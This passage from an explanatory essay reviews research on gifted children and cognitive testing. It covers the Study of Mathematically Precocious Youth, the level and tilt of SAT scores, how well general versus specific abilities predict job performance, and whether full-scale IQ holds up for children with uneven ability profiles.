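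The reversed pattern also applies only at the very top. Güllich and colleagues compare their results with earlier research on young people and on adults below world-class level, who generally did better later if they had performed better early and practiced their discipline more. For those adults, practice in other disciplines made almost no difference. A developer choosing among many small models of very different quality is more like the scout with 100,000 young athletes, for whom an early peak was a useful sign even though most of the eventual winners didn't have one.

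## Overall ability and best subject in talent searches and job selection

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth follows gifted children into adulthood and has tested them on more than one ability. The psychologist Julian Stanley started it at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and it has tracked about 5,000 people who did exceptionally well on the SAT by age 13.

On tests written for 13-year-olds, the ablest children all score near the top, which hides the differences between them. A harder test spreads them out, such as the SAT, a college admission test that Americans usually take at about 17. Its mathematics and verbal scores each go up to 800. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report in *Intellectual Precocity* that the top 1% spans more than a third of the whole range of ability. In the early years of their study, a 13-year-old needed 500 in SAT mathematics to be in the top 1 in 200, and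 700 to be in the top 1 in 10,000.

### Level and tilt

Researchers describe each child's pair of scores with two numbers:

level = mathematics + verbal

tilt = mathematics − verbal

Kato and Scherbaum (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance*, describe two people who both score 1,400 in total. One has 700 in each subject, and the other has 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal reasoning. Their overall level is the same, but only the second has a tilt, which is the 200-point difference between the two scores. Someone with 500 in mathematics and 300 in verbal reasoning has the same tilt at a much lower level.

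A person's better score combines the two:

best score = (level + size of the tilt)/2

The second person's better score is (1,400 + 200)/2, or 800. A talent scout who chooses children by their best subject therefore gives a point of difference between the two scores as much credit as a point in their total. If that difference is unrelated to how much people achieve, counting it only adds noise. The noise is small with two tests. In the ten-test model cut down to two tests, with ρ at 0.5, the better score correlates with general ability at 0.77 and the mean at 0.82.

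Kato and Scherbaum note that tilt was unrelated to total SAT scores in the gifted group, and see this as a sign that tilt measures something other than general ability. But arithmetic explains much of this result. The total is the sum of two scores and tilt is the difference between them. The covariance between a sum and a difference is the variance of the first score minus the variance of the second, which is zero whenever both tests have the same spread.

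### How much people achieved, and in what field

In 2007 Park, Lubinski and Benbow published results for 2,409 members of the study, 25 years after the members took the SAT. All had been in the top 1% for their age. According to Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13*, they had earned 817 patents and published 93 books. Those stronger in mathematics had accomplished more in science and engineering, and those stronger verbally had accomplished more in the humanities.

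People with higher overall scores achieved more. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants into quarters by combined score. The top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scholarly or literary publication, or an income in the top 5%. Differences in education don't fully explain this gap, since a similar one appears among people with the same level of education from universities of similar standing. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which fewer than 2% of people earn a doctorate and about 1% hold a patent.

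These findings contradict the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, also find little consistent evidence of a threshold for creativity. They note that several studies that seemed to find one had small samples.

Other work from the project covers further outcomes, listed here with the early measures that predicted them.

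| People | Later outcome | Early predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2,300 in the top 1% | Whether they had a doctorate, publication, patent or high income | Combined SAT score |
| 2,409 in the top 1% | Whether their achievements were in science or the humanities | Tilt |
| 160 with a publication or patent by age 48 | Which of four kinds of work they had produced | Mathematics, verbal and spatial scores |
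| 677 gifted youths | The field in which some became eminent by age 50 | Pattern of abilities and interests |

Some outcomes reflect both how much people achieve and the field they achieve it in. Patents, for example, are mostly technical achievements, and both overall ability and mathematical tilt predicted them. Narrower outcomes depend even more on the matching skill. Eighteen of the 2,409 children later held tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at leading American universities. Their average mathematics score at 13 was 697, and the lowest was 580, which is higher than the scores of more than 60% of SAT takers. These figures cover only the people who got such posts, so they don't show how many children with similar scores became professors.

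The early scores may also have helped cause the later achievements by getting the children more advanced teaching. Lubinski and Benbow report that gifted children who moved through school faster later produced more than equally able children who didn't.

### Who became eminent

Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, studied much rarer achievements. They counted people as eminent if they had creative and highly influential careers by age 50, for example as full professors at research universities, distinguished judges, executives of very large companies or award-winning writers. By this standard, about 81 of 677 gifted youths (12%) became eminent.

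The predictors were two composite scores, one for mathematical and scientific leanings and one for verbal and humanistic leanings. Each combined SAT results with answers to a values questionnaire. Bernstein and colleagues kept the weights that earlier research had set to predict what kind of degree people would have at 23. Thirty-five years after the tests, the composites still distinguished the fields in which people became eminent. This is stronger evidence than if the weights had been fitted to the final outcomes.

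The researchers repeated the analysis with 605 students from top American graduate programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, whom the project had first assessed at about 25. By age 50, 20% of them were eminent. In this group the mathematical and scientific composite not only indicated a field but also separated the eminent scientists from classmates with less distinguished careers. Among people already in a field, a specialised profile can therefore help to predict success in that field. But the composite includes interests, so the result can't be attributed to ability alone.

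The eminent scientists had also been more interested in science as students, less interested in other subjects, and more willing to put time and energy into their careers. That seems to conflict with the finding that Nobel laureates had more experience in other disciplines than other prize-winning scientists. But one study measured interest and the other measured experience, and someone may spend years in another field before settling on a single interest. The samples also differed, because the graduate students included many who left science altogether, whereas everyone in the Nobel comparison had won at least a national award.

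Interests and tilt also help explain why equally talented people choose different work. Lubinski and Benbow compare the science graduate students with 756 people whom talent searches had picked in their early teens for outstanding mathematical ability alone. The women in the talent-search group were as accomplished academically as the men, but their verbal scores were closer to their mathematics scores, they had broader interests, and they were less focused on science. The women among the graduate students had much the same profile as the men, with mathematics scores clearly higher than verbal scores.

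Lewis Terman, who began following gifted children in the 1920s, reached a similar view by the end of his career. He wrote that special talents "have to be backed up by a lot of Spearman's g", meaning general ability, and that tests of general ability don't predict the direction achievement will take.

### Beyond the top 1%

Everyone in the gifted samples was far above average, usually in more than one subject. The most extreme group was 320 people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in mathematics or verbal ability. Of these, 44% earned doctorates and 15% held patents. Duke University followed a similar group of 259, of whom 37% earned doctorates and 9% held patents.

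Many people in these two groups were much stronger in one subject than the other, but they were rarely just average in the weaker one. Some of those with the highest mathematics scores had verbal scores near the cutoff for the top 1%, and nearly all had estimated IQs above 160. Their later success is therefore not evidence that excelling in one subject makes up for mediocre general ability. Uneven scores are also more common in these groups than in general, because people could qualify with a high score in either subject.

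Samples with a wider range of ability show the same division between level and field. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (Coyle, 2018) describes research that used a survey of 8,989 young Americans, many of whom had taken college admission tests. Mathematical tilt predicted degrees and jobs in science and engineering, and verbal tilt predicted those in the humanities, with an average effect of about 0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. Kato and Scherbaum cite a separate study that followed a random sample of high-school students for 11 years after graduation and also found that their degrees and occupations varied with their pattern of abilities.

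Coyle attributes these results to a trade-off in which students who spend more time on mathematics get better at it but have less time for reading and writing. After controlling for general ability, strength in one area therefore goes with weakness in the other. Some of this pattern may come from how general ability is calculated. If it were the average of two scores, anyone above that average in one subject would have to be below it in the other. Coyle's studies estimated general ability from a dozen other tests, which weakens this objection but may not remove it.

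### A peak that the SAT missed

Spatial ability, the skill of turning and combining shapes in the mind, helps in engineering, but the SAT doesn't measure it. In the late 1970s, researchers also gave a spatial test to 563 members of the precocious youth study. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a scholarly publication. Of these, 65 had publications in science or engineering, 35 in biology or medicine, and 27 in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences, while the other 33 had only patents.

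Mathematics and verbal scores at age 13 explained 10.5% of the variation between the four groups. Adding the spatial score raised this to 18%. At 13, people who later earned patents tended to be stronger spatially than verbally, and those who later published in the humanities or social sciences showed the opposite pattern. Those who later published in science and engineering tended to score high on all three abilities.

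Vanderbilt University's *Early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation, especially in STEM fields* presents spatial ability as predicting creative achievement, and Lubinski and Benbow quote the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that spatial ability determines how far someone will go in science. The 18% figure doesn't support a claim that strong, because it concerns only which kind of work people produced and leaves out the 403 who had produced none.

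The result does show that a profile leaves out any ability that wasn't tested. David Lubinski, who co-directs the study, estimates that the usual searches for gifted children miss about half of the top 1% in spatial ability. A researcher reports in KQED's *why we need to value spatial creativity* that about 70% of the top 1% in spatial talent were outside the top 1% in both mathematics and verbal ability. These children aren't necessarily weak in those subjects, because even closely related measures pick out mostly different people at the extreme, as with early and late stars.

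Adding a spatial test would improve selection by either an average or a profile of scores. A search that used the mean of all three scores would find some of the missing children, while one that accepted the top 1% in any of the three would find everyone in the spatial top 1%. The second method is better for not overlooking future engineers, but the children it selects won't necessarily achieve more in general than those with the highest means.

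### General and specific abilities at work

Employers and armed forces often give every applicant the same set of tests and must decide how heavily to weight each one. Psychologists study this by measuring incremental validity, which is how much a prediction improves when another score is added to those already in use. They usually start with g, the general factor behind all the tests, and then check whether scores for specific abilities improve the prediction.

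The best-known study of this kind is Ree and Earles's "Not Much More Than g" (1991). It used the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, the military's entrance test, to predict how well more than 78,000 US Air Force recruits did in training for 82 jobs. Beyond general ability (g), specific abilities added very little to the prediction. Coyle, who argues for the importance of specific abilities, still reports that the parts of tests unrelated to g generally correlate with job training and productivity at less than 0.10, so they account for under 1% of the variation.

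General ability leaves most job performance unexplained too. Kato and Scherbaum put the current estimate of its correlation with performance at 0.24, or 0.31 after statistical corrections. Even at the higher figure, general ability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in performance between workers.

Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, argue that studies like that of Ree and Earles had little chance of finding that specific abilities matter beyond general ability (g), because the military battery mostly contains tests closely related to g. In one analysis, all but two of the subtests correlated with g at more than 0.79. At 0.79, g accounts for 62% of the variation in a subtest. If measurement error accounts for another 15%, only 23% is left for the specific ability. The military has since dropped the two subtests that were less closely related to g.

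Nye and colleagues therefore pooled results from studies of a wider range of abilities, including processing speed and the interpretation of sounds and images. The abilities least related to g substantially improved predictions of training and job performance. In an earlier study, tests that required people to perform tasks explained 8 to 10% of the variation in training results beyond what g explained. However, these tests mixed several abilities and also required physical coordination, so they don't show which ability improved the predictions.

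The researchers also disagree about whether a test should resemble the job. People who do well on a test that matches the job also tend to do well on the others, so different combinations of subtests can predict about equally well, even for accountants, whose number skills might seem to matter most. But *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites newer work from 2024 in which specific abilities added more to prediction when they matched the outcome.

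This research compares applicants on the same specific abilities rather than on each applicant's best subject. An airline that tests spatial skill considers every applicant's spatial score, high or low, and doesn't give equal credit for an excellent vocabulary. Specific abilities can therefore improve selection for a particular job, but this doesn't support the idea that outstanding ability in any subject is a sign of general promise.

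### Does tilt help within a job?

Kato and Scherbaum tested this more directly, with data on 23,994 workers in 80 jobs. They checked whether workers got better ratings from their supervisors when their tilt toward one ability over another matched the job's demands. The relationship was in the expected direction in 27 of 36 combinations of tilt and job. If either direction were equally likely, a result at least that good would happen by chance about once in 500 tries, but that estimate treats the combinations as independent, and they share workers and tests.

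The effect was tiny, averaging 0.04 for tilts that matched the job, so the better matched of two equally able workers would get the higher rating only about 51% of the time. On a scale where perfect prediction is 1, adding tilt to g improved predictions by an average of 0.007, and adding it to both g and the specific abilities improved them by 0.003. Kato and Scherbaum also say that tilt explained 7.1% of the total variance in performance. That is hard to reconcile with such small effects, and probably means 7.1% of the variance that all the predictors explained together.

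Tilt may add so little because it has already influenced which occupations people enter. People with strong mathematics and weaker verbal skills are more likely to become engineers, so engineers at the same firm have fairly similar tilts. Employers' hiring choices narrow the differences further.

Tilt is also harder to measure than level. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.7 and that 10% of the variation in each is error. Adding the scores keeps everything the tests share, so error makes up only 6% of the variation in the total. Subtracting one score from the other cancels most of what the tests share but not their errors, so error makes up 33% of the variation in the difference. A large gap between two scores is therefore much more likely to be partly luck than a high total is.

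### When the same IQ comes from uneven scores

The closest human test of whether a peak adds information to an average comes from children's IQ tests. A full-scale IQ combines scores for several abilities, such as verbal understanding, visual reasoning and speed. Two children can both have an IQ of about 100 when one scores 100 on every ability and the other scores 130, 110, 90 and 70. Many psychologists learn in training to treat the second child's overall score as meaningless and interpret the separate scores instead.

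Watkins, Glutting and Lei (2007), in *Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability*, tested this with three groups of 412, 460 and 136 participants. The 460 were in special education. Within each group, the researchers matched people with uneven scores to people with even scores who had the same IQ and were similar in age, gender and ethnicity. They then examined how well the overall score predicted results on reading and mathematics tests. Their approach amounts to fitting a formula such as

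achievement = a + b × IQ + c × unevenness + d × IQ × unevenness

If uneven children did better or worse than expected from their IQ, c would differ from zero. If IQ predicted achievement less well for them, d would differ from zero. IQ predicted achievement in all three groups, and neither of the other two terms was statistically significant.

Among children with the same overall score, those with more uneven abilities usually have higher peaks and deeper troughs. The uneven children did not clearly do better than their matched partners, as they should have if peaks deserved extra weight. The finding is limited to school achievement, and a small benefit could have gone undetected. It also doesn't rule out that particular peaks help, as a verbal peak might with reading.

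Fiorello and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that IQ doesn't properly represent the ability of children with very uneven scores. Slaughter (2023), in *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ*, recounts how they divided children by whether their scores were flat or uneven and analysed what made up the IQ in each group. IQ consisted mostly of what the separate scores had in common in the flat group, and mostly of what was unique to each score in the uneven group. They later repeated the result with children who had disabilities.

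Several researchers objected to their method. One problem is that the sorting helps to create the result. If researchers put every child whose scores agree in one group, the scores in that group will have more in common than the scores in the other group, whatever the scores measure. The analysis also doesn't show whether the overall score predicts anything, which Watkins and colleagues tested directly.

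Later studies have mostly supported the overall score, including one with about three years between the IQ and achievement tests. *Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score* (McGill, 2016) found that five separate ability scores added only trivially to the overall score's predictions of achievement. Slaughter tested 1,211 people who had come to a university clinic for assessment, 616 of whom had significantly uneven scores. For those 616, the overall score was again a strong predictor and each separate score added little, though the four separate scores together contributed significantly.

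The overall score can be the best single predictor and still leave out information a teacher needs. A child who scores 130 for verbal understanding and 70 for speed may do better with extra time, but an IQ of 100 does not show this. However, Slaughter cites many studies that cast doubt on whether detailed readings of such profiles are reliable or improve diagnosis and treatment.

### Savants

Savants have an exceptional skill, typically extremely fast mental calculation or near-photographic memory, but low general ability. According to the blog post *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, these skills usually, but not always, come at a cost to general intelligence and everyday functioning. The post is informal and cites no clinical studies of savants, so it can't establish how common it is to have both such a skill and low general ability.

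Savants prove that a peak can occur without broad ability, but they don't show whether it usually does. Most gifted children with exceptional mathematics scores also had high verbal scores. The type of test probably matters, because SAT problems call for reasoning that many other tasks also require, whereas someone can multiply large numbers very quickly without being able to do much else. Coyle describes an analysis of a standard adult intelligence test in which the subtests most closely related to g also best predicted school grades and class rank.
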